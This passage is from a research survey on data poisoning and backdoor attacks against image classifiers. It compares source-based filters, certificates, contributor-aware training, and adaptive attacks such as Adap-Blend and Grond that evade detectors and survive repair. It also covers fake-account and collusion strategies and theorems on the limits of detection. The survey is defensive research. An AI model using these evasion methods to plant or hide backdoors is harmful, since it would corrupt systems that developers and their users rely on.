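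The second term doesn't shrink when more sources join, and replacing the filter with another method can't remove this limit. For any method, there is a distribution for which the error exceeds α/(8m) with a probability of more than 1 in 20. For example, suppose a picture appears in fewer than one in five honest sources. If a fifth of all sources are malicious, they can include the picture equally often with the wrong label, while most honest sources contain no evidence about its label. Adding more sources of the same size increases both groups in the same proportion.

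### Twenty large sources or a million small ones

The table applies these formulas to two datasets in which the attacker controls a fifth of the sources.

| | 20 sources of 10,000 images | 1,000,000 sites of 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Total images | 200,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 1/√(km) | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| α/√m | 0.0020 | 0.0200 |
| Sum of the two terms | 0.0045 | 0.0201 |
| Lower bound, α/(8m) | 0.0000025 | 0.00025 |

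The second dataset has 500 times as many images, yet its upper bound is about 4.5 times as high and its lower bound is 100 times as high. The sums are useful only for comparison because they leave out the constants. With the constants included, at 95% confidence, the guarantee for 20 large sources allows at least 9 percentage points of extra error. For a million small sites, it allows more than 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

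This is a problem for web data, where many sites supply only a few pictures each. Merging small sites into larger groups doesn't solve it, because one malicious site corrupts its whole group. If a fifth of the sites are malicious, a random group of four has a 59% chance of including at least one, so most groups would be corrupt and the theorem would no longer apply.

### Honest differences and hidden backdoors

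The theorem assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution, but real websites don't. A car dealer's photographs look little like a wildlife magazine's, so a filter that accepts whatever resembles the majority could reject the magazine. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao for sources that have different kinds of input but the same labeling rule. In that setting, a learner can find a reliable classifier for each source, but not a single classifier that is reliable for all of them.

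Group robustness methods aim for good accuracy on every group in the data, including small ones. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) used a range of poisoning attacks to show that these methods have trouble telling legitimate minority examples from poisons. Giving unusual images more weight may therefore strengthen an attack, but deleting them may harm the people or places they represent.

The choice of classifier matters too. A large neural network can memorise 10,000 images, so some setting of its parameters would classify one honest source perfectly and another entirely wrong. The discrepancy between any two sources would then be close to 1, and the filter couldn't distinguish them. The method is better suited to simple classifiers on top of fixed features, but someone has to train the network that supplies those features.

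Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem does not rule out a backdoor, because it limits only the average error on ordinary pictures. In the example with 20 sources, the threshold in the proof allows a discrepancy of at least 0.115. Adding 25 poisons to a source of 10,000 images changes any classifier's error rate on that source by at most 0.0025, so the source would almost certainly pass. The filter would be much more likely to catch the 5,000 images labelled "deer", since a good classifier would get nearly all of them wrong. To pass the filter, an attacker therefore has to keep the poisons rare within each source, which Narcissus does anyway.

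*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that in the classic model of malicious noise, the attacker's only goal is to raise the overall error rate. Defending against attacks on chosen test images requires a different kind of guarantee.

### Measuring sources against a trusted one

If more than half the sources may be malicious, a majority can't settle anything, and the developer needs a source known to be honest. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare every source with a small trusted dataset S_T. They don't accept or reject sources outright, but give each one a weight wᵢ. The weights are never negative, add up to 1 and minimise

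Σᵢ wᵢ d(Sᵢ, S_T) + λ √(Σᵢ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the number of examples from source i. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours spreading the weight, so that the classifier learns from as many examples as possible. With a very large λ, the method amounts to training on everything, and with λ near zero it relies on the closest source alone. The developer chooses λ by testing different values on the trusted data.

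Konstantinov and Lampert tried this on 37,322 photographs of animals, with 85 yes-or-no questions such as whether the animal is black. They used simple linear classifiers on features from a network trained on ImageNet. In each run they formed 60 groups of 500 images, took one group as the trusted set and corrupted some of the others in one of six ways, such as blurring the images, swapping their red and blue channels or shuffling their labels. When 50 of the 59 untrusted groups were corrupt, the method had a clearly lower error than training on all the data in 468 of the 510 combinations of question and corruption type, and a clearly higher error in none. When all 59 were corrupt, it did as well as training on the trusted group alone.

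The method also handled sources that differ for reasons other than an attack. In a test on reviews of 957 Amazon products, with each product treated as a source, its average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% when training only on the product in question and 31.2% when pooling all the reviews.

These results show that a trusted source can protect a classifier even when most of the data is bad. They provide less evidence about poisoning, since nobody designed the corruptions to deceive the method, and none of them was a backdoor. A few images with a trigger would hardly affect the discrepancy here either. If the trusted source is malicious, the method helps the attacker by giving the most weight to whatever data resembles that source.

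### Poisons that an honest source might have supplied

Some attacks don't need unusual data at all. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, allow every source to have its own distribution, and consider an attacker who wants the classifier to get one particular test picture wrong. Let μ be the probability that this happens without an attack, because honest training data varies by chance. Let q be the share of sources that the attacker controls, and p the degree to which the attacker can change what those sources supply, with p = 1 for complete control. Apart from an error that the attacker can make as small as desired, some attack raises the probability to at least

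μ^(1 − pq)

With complete control of 4 sources out of 20, a probability of 10% becomes about 16%, and one of 1% becomes about 2.5%.

Whenever a controlled source has to supply an example, the attacker draws one as the source normally would, then simulates the rest of the data collection and the training. If the simulated classifier misclassifies the target image, the attacker submits the example. Otherwise, the attacker draws another and repeats the simulation. The source could have supplied every submitted image anyway, and each label is correct if the source's labels normally are, so inspecting the images one at a time would reveal nothing wrong.

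The attack is less serious than it sounds, because the attacker must be able to sample from the other sources and simulate the training many times for each example, which would take an extreme amount of computation with a large neural network. The attack also only increases an existing risk, so if μ is zero, it stays zero. The result is therefore consistent with the work of Konstantinov and colleagues, in which errors become rarer as each honest source supplies more data. But it applies to every training method, including those that filter by source, so whoever controls part of an uncertain dataset always has some influence.

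### One classifier for each contributor

A developer can also let the sources check each other after training. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a dataset with an attacker in it must have had at least two contributors, and that developers can easily record who supplied what. Their method doesn't try to find the attacker:

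1. For each contributor, take that person's images with their labels, and everyone else's images without labels.
2. Train a separate classifier on this mixture by semi-supervised learning, which uses a network's own confident predictions as labels for the unlabelled images.
3. Let all the classifiers vote on each new picture. Dawson and colleagues used a weighted vote that takes account of how far the classifiers agree.

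Suppose contributor 3 adds a patch to photographs of trucks and labels them "deer". The classifier for contributor 3 learns the backdoor. The other classifiers receive the patched trucks without that label, so they ignore the patch, classify the images as trucks, and outvote the third classifier.

In the CIFAR-10 test, one of the five contributors was an attacker who supplied 10% of the data. Every image the attacker supplied had a visible patch and the wrong label. The table shows accuracy with one attacker and with three attackers, who together supplied 30% of the data.

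| Test | Pooled training | One classifier per contributor |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, clean images | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| One attacker, images with the trigger | 12.3% | 93.4% |
| Three attackers, clean images | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| Three attackers, images with each trigger | 6.5% to 11.5% | 92.5% to 92.6% |

The pooled classifier was a different network that Dawson and colleagues trained in a simpler way, so the gain on clean images isn't evidence for the defence. But the contrast on images with a trigger is far too large for those differences to explain. On traffic signs the gap was even wider, at 97.6% compared with 0.5%.

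The result with three attackers is less reassuring than it looks because each attacker used a different trigger and target class, so each trigger could fool only one of the five classifiers. If the three had agreed on one trigger and target, they would have had three of the five votes while supplying less than a third of the data. A weighted vote might not help, since it could give more weight to the three classifiers that agree.

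Clean-label attacks are also a concern, because Dawson and colleagues rely on the other classifiers never seeing the attacker's false label. A bird altered by Narcissus still looks like a bird, so the other classifiers will probably label it "bird" themselves and learn the trigger along with it. The experiments did not include an attacker who designs unlabelled images to mislead semi-supervised learning. Because every classifier trains on images from every contributor, one malicious contributor could in principle influence all five votes.

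The method also needs each contributor to cover every class. If a contributor photographs only birds, a classifier trained on that person's labels would tend to label every image "bird". In the first test, the four honest contributors had about 11,000 labelled images each.

### Certificates counted in sources

If each source can influence only one vote, the developer can prove how many sources an attacker would have to control to change the result. Partition aggregation normally assigns images to parts individually, so a source with 5,000 images could influence all 250 networks in an ensemble. Assigning all of a source's images to the same part prevents this. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does the same for federated learning, in which many contributors, called clients, train a model together without handing over their data. It hashes each client's user ID to choose its group,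 trains one model per group and takes a vote among the models.

Partition aggregation's formula then gives the number of malicious sources a result can withstand, rather than the number of changed images. In the opening example, the developer could train one network on each of the 20 sources. If 15 networks vote "stop sign", 4 vote "speed limit" and one votes for something else, the answer stays the same even if five sources are malicious and all 25,000 of their images are poisoned. Replacing all of a source's pictures counts as one change, because the source keeps its name and stays in the same part. When the certificate counts images, each altered picture counts as two changes.

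Cao and colleagues divided the MNIST handwritten digits among 1,000 clients and put the clients into 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, the ensemble had a certified accuracy of 81%. Those clients would hold about 6,000 images, whereas a certificate that counts images could never cover more than 250 with 500 networks. When the clients' data differed more, the highest certified accuracy was 74%, so differences among honest clients reduce certified accuracy here too. An ordinary model trained with all the clients had no certified accuracy against even one malicious client.

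With few sources, overlapping groups can give slightly larger certificates. For example, twenty sources form 190 pairs, and five malicious sources would appear in 85 of them, or 45%. If the developer trained on only ten non-overlapping pairs, the five could appear in half of them. Training 190 networks for this small gain is practical only when each one takes little compute to train.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general theorem. It divides the data into a portion known to be clean, which every network may use, and units that an attacker might alter. A unit can be anything, such as an image, a label or a source, as long as the rule that assigns it to a part doesn't depend on the other units. The prediction is safe if the number of altered units, multiplied by the number of parts each can reach, is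 within the certificate's limit. For instance, if a photo agency supplies pictures through two domains that fall into different parts, the developer should count the agency as reaching two parts.

Gosch and colleagues also show that having too little data in each part can reduce accuracy. They worked with graphs, which are sets of linked items such as scientific papers that cite each other. On one dataset with seven classes, accuracy fell from about 79% to about 40% when they divided the labels into 80 parts. They recovered much of the loss with self-training, in which each network labels more examples for itself.

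They haven't tested this on images, but the idea might repair contributor-aware training. If the unlabelled images came from a collection that no attacker could tamper with, instead of from the other contributors, each contributor would again affect only one vote. The developer would gain a certificate and keep much of the benefit of the extra images, but such a collection would be hard to find.

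### Fake and colluding sources

The protection offered by a certificate that covers 40 sources depends on how the developer defines a source. Cao and colleagues note that an attacker can use one powerful computer to simulate many smartphones, each with its own user ID. The proof still holds, but the limit of 40 then applies to accounts rather than people. If registration is free, an attacker can exceed that limit with 41 accounts, which cost little more than one. Websites are harder to fake in large numbers, though an attacker can buy expired domains cheaply.

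Fake identities also undermine the other methods in this section. With enough accounts, an attacker can defeat the discrepancy filter by controlling more than half the sources, win the vote in contributor-aware training, or spread poisoned images so thinly that no account has a suspicious number of flags. Limiting each source's share of a class also fails, because 20 accounts can each stay under a 10% limit and together supply most of the class.

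Collusion has the same effect without any fake accounts, and recent work still tends to assume it doesn't happen. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) applies a similar idea to cloud companies. A customer sends the same training job to several providers, some of them honest, and compares the results to look for backdoors. The method assumes that the providers do not collude and that malicious ones don't plant identical backdoors. These assumptions may be reasonable for competing companies with reputations to protect, but they are much less reasonable for anonymous accounts, which may all belong to the same person.

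Developers can make fake sources harder to create by requiring a payment, a verified organisation or an account that existed long before the project began. They can also treat domains with the same owner or hosting arrangement as one source. Each merger makes the certificate harder to undermine with fake sources but leaves fewer votes. Large platforms are difficult to count. If a photo-sharing site counts as one source, a single malicious user can corrupt a vote that is also based on millions of honest pictures, but if every user counts separately, the attacker can open as many accounts as the platform allows.

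## Do the detectors survive an attacker who knows how they work?

An attacker who opens extra accounts to stay under a limit on each source is adapting to the defence. Attackers can adapt to detectors too, since researchers usually publish how their detectors work. Most of the detection rates given so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, so they may greatly overstate how well it would catch an attacker who has read the paper.

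### What a fair test requires

Let H(D, A) be the harm that remains when a defender uses defence D and an attacker uses attack A, for example the attack success rate after retraining. A researcher who tries k known attacks learns the largest of H(D, A₁), …, H(D, A_k). The defender needs to know

max over A in B of H(D, A)

where B contains every attack within the attacker's budget. If the known attacks are in B, the tested figure can't exceed this maximum, but it can be far below it. An adaptive test searches B for the attack that does best against D. The search may also miss the best attack, so a detector that fails has a proven weakness, while one that passes may only have faced a poor attacker.

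In a fair test, the attacker knows the detector and its settings. The test should fix in advance how many examples the attacker may poison and whether the attacker also controls the training, and it should measure the final network's errors as well as the detection rate. The attack also has to target the assumption the detector relies on. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a detector that assumes a trigger's features are separable from those of the class, and tests it against a published adaptive attack and a new one aimed at that assumption.

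### Filters for simple classifiers

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang reported an early test of this kind in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They studied untargeted poisoning of linear classifiers. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, and could add 3% poisoned data. Each filter deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class.

The tests used five filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters, and the other three deleted, respectively, examples with a high loss, examples far from their nearest neighbours, and examples that fitted the main directions of the data poorly. The attack had to work against every filter, so the table gives the error that remained under the most effective filter.

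| Dataset | Training examples | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 1.3% | 8% |
| All ten handwritten digits | 60,000 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 4,137 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried evaded the filters. An improved version of one attack raised the error on the Enron emails to only 10.0% when the defender deleted examples with a high loss. When they adapted it to that filter as well, the error was more than twice as high, so testing only the earlier version would have made the filter look much more effective than it was.

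The filters protected images better than text, and the attacks did almost no damage on the task of telling two digits apart. This fits the certificates Steinhardt and colleagues had calculated for the same data. But the experiments didn't test backdoors or neural networks trained on poisoned images, so they don't show how well filters in feature space would work.

### Filters that use a network's features

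Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tested those filters against an attacker who also controls the training. They poisoned 5% of both CIFAR-10 and a traffic sign dataset, and used two network designs. Against an ordinary backdoor, spectral signatures left at most 2.4% of the poisons in the data, and the attack success rate after retraining was 0% to 1.5%. Against the adaptive attack, spectral signatures left 47% to 69% of the poisons, and the success rate was 90% to 97%.

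Activation clustering did no better. The backdoor's success rate after retraining rose from at most 1.9% to between 74% and 96%, even though the researchers always removed the cluster with more poison. They also tried pruning, which deletes the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger. In one CIFAR-10 network, removing the backdoor completely this way reduced clean accuracy to about 20%.

This attacker is a dishonest supplier of trained models, so the result is less relevant to poisoned web data. The filters failed because they used features from a network that the attacker had trained to hide the difference between poisoned and clean images. A developer who collects the data and trains a new network would compute different features. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives some evidence that this matters. It describes a defence that guides poisoned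 and clean images through different branches of a network during training. Against an attacker who had trained a CIFAR-10 network to make the two kinds of image look alike, the defence cut the attack success rate from 80.84% to 1.90%. The paper explains that the disguise is hard to transfer to a network trained without the attacker's objective.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that an attacker who controls only the data can still largely close the gap in feature space. They designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, and compared them with six ordinary ones. Each attack put 150 poisoned images labelled as the target class into CIFAR-10, or 0.3% of the dataset. The table shows detection rates for four detectors, including SCAn, which also looks for separate groups within a class.

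| Detector | Six ordinary attacks | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE's results show the weakness most clearly, because it had reduced the success rates of the ordinary attacks to 7.7% or less. After it filtered the data, Adap-Blend still worked 69.0% of the time and Adap-Patch 94.8%. Running all four detectors would not have helped much, since the attacks were designed to violate an assumption that all four share.

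Qi and colleagues still found some difference between poisoned and clean images when they fit the best dividing line using the true labels for which images were poisoned. A defender doesn't have those labels, but the remaining difference means a better detector may be possible.

### Hiding from detection and surviving repair

Even if poisoned images get past the data filter, the developer can still inspect the trained network and repair it with a small trusted set. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that researchers underestimate defences by testing these steps separately. An attacker who uses more poisoned images gives the network a stronger response to the trigger, which is harder to remove but easier to find.

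They define detection as a game:

1. Collect one dataset of n clean and m poisoned images, and another of n + m clean images.
2. Train a network on each.
3. Toss a coin to choose one network, and give it to the defender with r trusted, labelled images.
4. The defender wins by correctly guessing whether the network has a backdoor.

Random guessing wins the first game half the time. The experiments measure detectability by AUROC. A second game measures how well the attack survives after the defender filters the data, trains the network and repairs it. The defender may lose at most 2 percentage points of clean accuracy, and the repair counts as successful if the attack then works on no more than 5% of pictures.

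The limit on lost accuracy matters because a defence could otherwise remove any backdoor by erasing the whole network. To tune the defences fairly, Lukas and Kerschbaum had the defender plant a known backdoor in a network and choose the settings that removed it best.

Their repair method retrains a copy of the network on the trusted images, keeping its parameters close to the original's but pushing its feature space away. Clean images keep their labels because the trusted set contains similar ones, but nothing in that set preserves the response to the trigger. Their detector then searches for a trigger that fools the original network but not the repaired copy. This should exclude many natural triggers, which are likely to fool both.

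On CIFAR-10, five BadNets poisons gave an attack success rate of 69% and a detection AUROC of only 0.56. Twenty poisons raised the success rate to 99% and the AUROC to 0.80. Repairing the model to remove the backdoor lowered accuracy by about 1 point with 10 poisons and nearly 2 points with 2,000. The next table gives the results for six attacks on ImageNet, with repairs that used trusted sets of 1% and 2.5% of the training data.

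| Attack | Success before repair | AUROC of the detector | Success after repair, 1% trusted | Success after repair, 2.5% trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97% | 0.97 | 20% | 4% |
| Adap-Blend | 56% | 0.95 | 44% | 5% |
| Adap-Patch | 75% | 1.00 | 48% | 3% |
| Refool | 74% | 1.00 | 3% | 1% |
| Adv | 46% | 0.55 | 7% | 2% |
| WaNet | 20% | 0.63 | 2% | 1% |

With the smaller trusted set, a defender who only repaired the network would leave Adap-Patch working on almost half of all pictures. A defender who only ran the detector would probably miss Adv. Doing both would handle both attacks reasonably well, so a developer should repair a network even if it passes inspection. Refool was easy to detect and easy to remove, so an attack that is easy to detect isn't necessarily hard to remove, or the reverse.

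Combining defences helps when evading one makes an attack easier for another to stop. The benefit also depends on a clean trusted set, because a few poisoned images in it can undermine a repair. A trusted set of 2.5% of ImageNet is about 31,000 verified images, which few developers will have.

### How far the trade-off holds

Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed two attacks against their own defences. The first used only poisoned data and still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair, even with a trusted set of 5%, but it was easy to detect. In the second, the attacker controlled the training process. This attack succeeded at least 75% of the time after repair, and the detection AUROC was no more than 0.66, so it largely avoided the trade-off between surviving repair and avoiding detection.

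Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, found a similar division when they tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. Attacks that hid in the images or in feature space still made a few neurons react strongly to the trigger, and defences that examine or adjust the network's parameters could exploit this. The researchers then designed an attack, Grond, to avoid leaving traces in the images, feature space or parameters. It resisted pruning, fine-tuning, model inspection, input screening and confusion training, but it too requires the attacker to control training.

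*IU* (2026) may describe an exception. After fine-tuning to repair the model, its attack on ImageNet still succeeded 65.3% of the time at a poison rate of 0.16%, and 81.9% at 0.39%. Two other repair methods, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, mostly reduced the success rate by less than 5 points, and detectors such as STRIP and SCALE-UP scored poorly. The test allowed the defender 1% trusted data and a 2-point loss of accuracy, as Lukas and Kerschbaum had. However, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation had already failed against most of the attacks in Lukas and Kerschbaum's ImageNet tests. Their own repair method and detector would be a harder test.

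The trade-off has been observed in particular attacks, but nobody has proved that every data poisoner faces it. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch, but for ImageNet and CLIP they added the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean network. Poisoning present from the start may be harder or easier to remove. On ImageNet, they also had to repeat each clean-label poison 50 times during training to make the attack effective enough to study. For CLIP, the detector worked reliably, but removing many of the backdoors would have reduced accuracy by up to 8 points. They did not test triggerless poisoning.

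### The defenders' replies

One response is to use a detector that doesn't depend on poisoned and clean images separating naturally in feature space. In confusion training, for example, the defender changes the training to force them apart. Qi and colleagues used it to find 96.0% of the Adap-Patch poisons and 96.2% of the Adap-Blend poisons on CIFAR-10, with false alarm rates of 2.8% and 3.5%. These results show that confusion training doesn't share the older detectors' weakness. They are a poor test of its own weaknesses, because both attacks target separation. Narcissus had already exposed one of those weaknesses, though it wasn't designed to do so.

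Some recent defences have faced attackers who know them:

- **TED-LaST.** *TED-LaST* (2025) tests a detector based on the topology of feature space, meaning how samples relate to their neighbours, against published adaptive attacks and strengthened versions of them. Precision, the share of flagged samples that are malicious, was above 90%. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and detection rate R, was above 85%. Those two limits still allow the detector to miss about a quarter of the malicious samples.
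- **CLIP-guided separation.** *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a method that compares the suspect network's predictions with CLIP's. In one test, the attacker knew the defence but controlled only the poisons. Many samples with a weak trigger escaped, while the method caught most of those with a strong one. The poison rate was 5%, so the test says little about attacks that need only a few dozen images.
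- **Decoy shortcuts.** The 2026 defence that cut an attack from 80.84% to 1.90% passed two other adaptive tests as well. In the test described above, though, the attacker had optimised the disguise for a different training procedure from the one the defender used. Poisons designed for the defender's own procedure would be more demanding.

Defenders can also reply that an attacker who needs a strong backdoor may have to accept a higher risk of discovery. Qi and colleagues made Adap-Blend harder to detect by adding more altered images with correct labels, but its success rate had fallen from 89.0% to 74.1% by the time SPECTRE found none of the poisons. Both of their attacks also became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled poisons instead of 150.

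Attackers sometimes sacrifice little to evade a detector. Against STRIP, which screens pictures after the network is in use, the strongest version of Adap-Patch's trigger worked 97.5% of the time, but STRIP flagged 99.0% of the attacker's pictures. With a weaker trigger, the attack worked 59.7% of the time and STRIP flagged 35.0%. Even if every flagged picture had fooled the network, about a quarter of all the attacker's pictures would have fooled it and passed the screen. Attacking simple classifiers doesn't take much computing time either. One of the attacks by Koh and colleagues needed 27 seconds to raise the error on the Enron emails to 17%.

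A third reply is that a real attacker doesn't know which network the developer will train, or how, and the choice of network can greatly affect detection. SPECTRE's near-total failure came from tests with a small network of 270,000 parameters. When Qi and colleagues used one with 11.2 million, SPECTRE found 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poisons and 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poisons on CIFAR-10. But it found none on traffic signs with the same network, and none on CIFAR-10 with two other designs, so a developer who doesn't know the attack can't count on choosing a favourable network.

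Koh and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker doesn't know exactly how the classifier will be trained. They designed poisons for one way of training the Enron classifier, then changed the loss function or the training algorithm. The attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but deleting examples with a high loss now greatly reduced the damage. But stronger regularisation, which limits how far a classifier can adjust to individual examples, generally made the attacks more harmful when the defender filtered by distance from the class centre.

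### What would settle the question

Lukas and Kerschbaum want researchers to test new attacks and defences for both detectability and survival. A public challenge could make this combined test standard. TrojAI already separated the people who planted backdoors from those who built the detectors. An adaptive challenge would also let attackers read each detector's code before choosing their poisons.

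The organisers would need to fix the attackers' budgets, for example at 25, 150 and 500 altered images in CIFAR-10, and train every network themselves so that nobody else could control the training. Some datasets should be clean, to measure false alarms. The organisers would judge each defence by the attack success rate that remains, the clean accuracy lost and the number of trusted images used. Several independent teams should attack each defence, and its designers should be able to revise it between rounds. If a defence still worked at a given budget after several rounds, developers would have much better evidence than they have now, though only for the datasets and kinds of attack in the challenge.

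## Can poisoning be detected without assumptions about the data?

Testing detectors against attacks can expose a weak detector, but it can't show whether a better one would catch every attack. Theorists have studied that question, and several of their answers are negative. The answers depend on what the attacker controls, and someone who plants pictures on the web controls much less than someone who trains the network.

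### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that a trigger is a feature like any other in the data. A network learns to associate antlers with "deer" because the two occur together, and a yellow square with "speed limit" for the same reason. Pasting antlers onto other CIFAR-10 pictures makes networks more likely to call them deer, and a small tennis ball has a similar effect on ImageNet classifiers, although nobody planted either trigger.

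Khaddaj and colleagues planted a backdoor that could pass as natural by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and leaving the labels alone. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The altered cat pictures were still correctly labelled, and a clean dataset could easily contain similar ones.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of otters, 200 of them with a yellow buoy in the background, and no other picture shows a buoy. Perhaps a photographer worked in a harbour where otters rest beside buoys, or perhaps an attacker edited the buoys in. If the editing is good enough, both histories could produce the same dataset D. By Bayes' rule,

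P(attack | D) / P(no attack | D) = [P(D | attack) / P(D | no attack)] × [P(attack) / P(no attack)]

If D is equally likely under both histories, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the pictures provide no evidence either way. A detector that flags the 200 pictures finds 200 poisoned pictures under one history and raises 200 false alarms under the other. To do better, the defender needs outside information, such as the photographer's original files.

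The argument rules out a general test for malice, but a developer can still try to repair the weakness, as they could with any natural trigger. The argument is also weaker for dirty-label attacks, since anyone who knows what trucks look like can reject a marked truck labelled "deer", although that knowledge is an assumption about clean data.

### A proof that no detector works for everything

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of argument into a theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Like a web attacker, their attacker replaces part of the training data but doesn't change the training procedure. The detector is given all N training examples and the exact distribution of clean data, but not the distribution of the poisons. The total variation distance between the clean and poison distributions is at least 1 − β,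 so they hardly overlap when β is small.

If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack for which it does no better than a coin toss. If there are K possible examples, a detector can keep its error probability at or below α in every case only if

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (βK − 1) log(1/2α))

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so K is about 10^7,398 before counting labels. With β = 0.01 and α = 0.25, the detector would need roughly 10^3,698 training images.

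A simple case shows why the number is so large. Suppose all K pictures are equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws poisons only from a secret 1% of them. The distance between the clean and poison distributions is 0.99, yet every poison could also have appeared in clean data. Only repeated pictures would reveal that some came from a smaller set, and with so many possible pictures there would be no repeats.

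This case also shows the theorem's main weakness, that the poisons don't have to do any harm. A secret 1% chosen at random has no common pattern for a network to learn, so it would make a useless backdoor. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors work in particular settings, and conclude that each detector must assume something about the attacker, openly or not. If clean data could never contain a poison, β would be 0 and the theorem would no longer rule out detection, which is consistent with Pan and colleagues' earlier result on perfect detectors.

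### What each kind of defence assumes

Khaddaj and colleagues examined existing defences and identified the first four assumptions in the table. The last two come from methods that use training behaviour or trusted images.

| Defence | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE | Poisoned and clean images separate in feature space | The attacker closes the gap, as Adap-Blend does |
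| Trigger inversion | The trigger is small or has some other known form | The trigger is a hat or another natural object |
| Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Training on poisons doesn't improve accuracy on clean images | Clean-label poisons also teach the network about their class |
| Partition aggregation | Features found in many images are enough for good accuracy | Some classes depend on rare features |
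| Anti-Backdoor Learning | The network learns poisons faster than clean images | The poisons are few or hard to learn |
| Confusion training, ASSET, SCR | The trusted images are clean and represent the rest | A poison gets into the trusted set |

If partition aggregation's assumption is wrong, the cost is accuracy. The other failures can let poisons through.

### Looking for the strongest feature

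Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that an attacker can't break so easily: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the average output of networks trained with exactly k examples of a feature, measured on other examples that have it. The output is the margin by which a network favours the example's given label. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the result. A successful backdoor must have a high strength at some k, because the trigger does nothing when there are no poisons and works well when all of them are present. If some natural feature with the same number of examples is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to single out the weaker one.

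The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the detector looks for a group of images that strongly support each other:

1. Train many networks on random subsets of the data and record their outputs on every image.
2. For each image z, fit a list of weights w_z, one for every training image, whose sum over a subset predicts the output on z after training on that subset. A large weight means that including one image makes the network more confident in the label of the other.
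3. Search for a group of p images whose average weight on each other is as far as possible above the average weight of the remaining images on them.
4. Repeat the search from 1,000 random starting points for each of several values of p, and delete the images that appear most often in the results.

If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, and the weights predict well enough, the best possible group consists exactly of the images with the trigger. Finding that group is too slow in practice, so the detector uses an approximate search that lacks this guarantee.

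The tests covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 networks trained for each attack. For four of these attacks, the table shows how many images with the trigger the retrained network classified correctly. The percentages in the first column show how much of the training set was poisoned.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest feature |
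|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label with adversarial changes, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label without them, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new detector kept this accuracy above 83% in all eight tests. Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better in six of them but failed on one of the attacks that violate its assumption. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points with the strongest-feature detector, probably in part because it deleted 10% of the data, or 20% in one case.

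The assumption failed at first for the dirty-label attack with 5% poisons. Random halves of the data still held so many poisons that adding another had almost no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead restored the signal, but the defender has to choose this training share without knowing how many poisons there are. The method also deletes a fixed share of the images whether or not there was an attack, so in a clean dataset it would remove examples of some useful natural feature.

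### When a classifier has room for a backdoor

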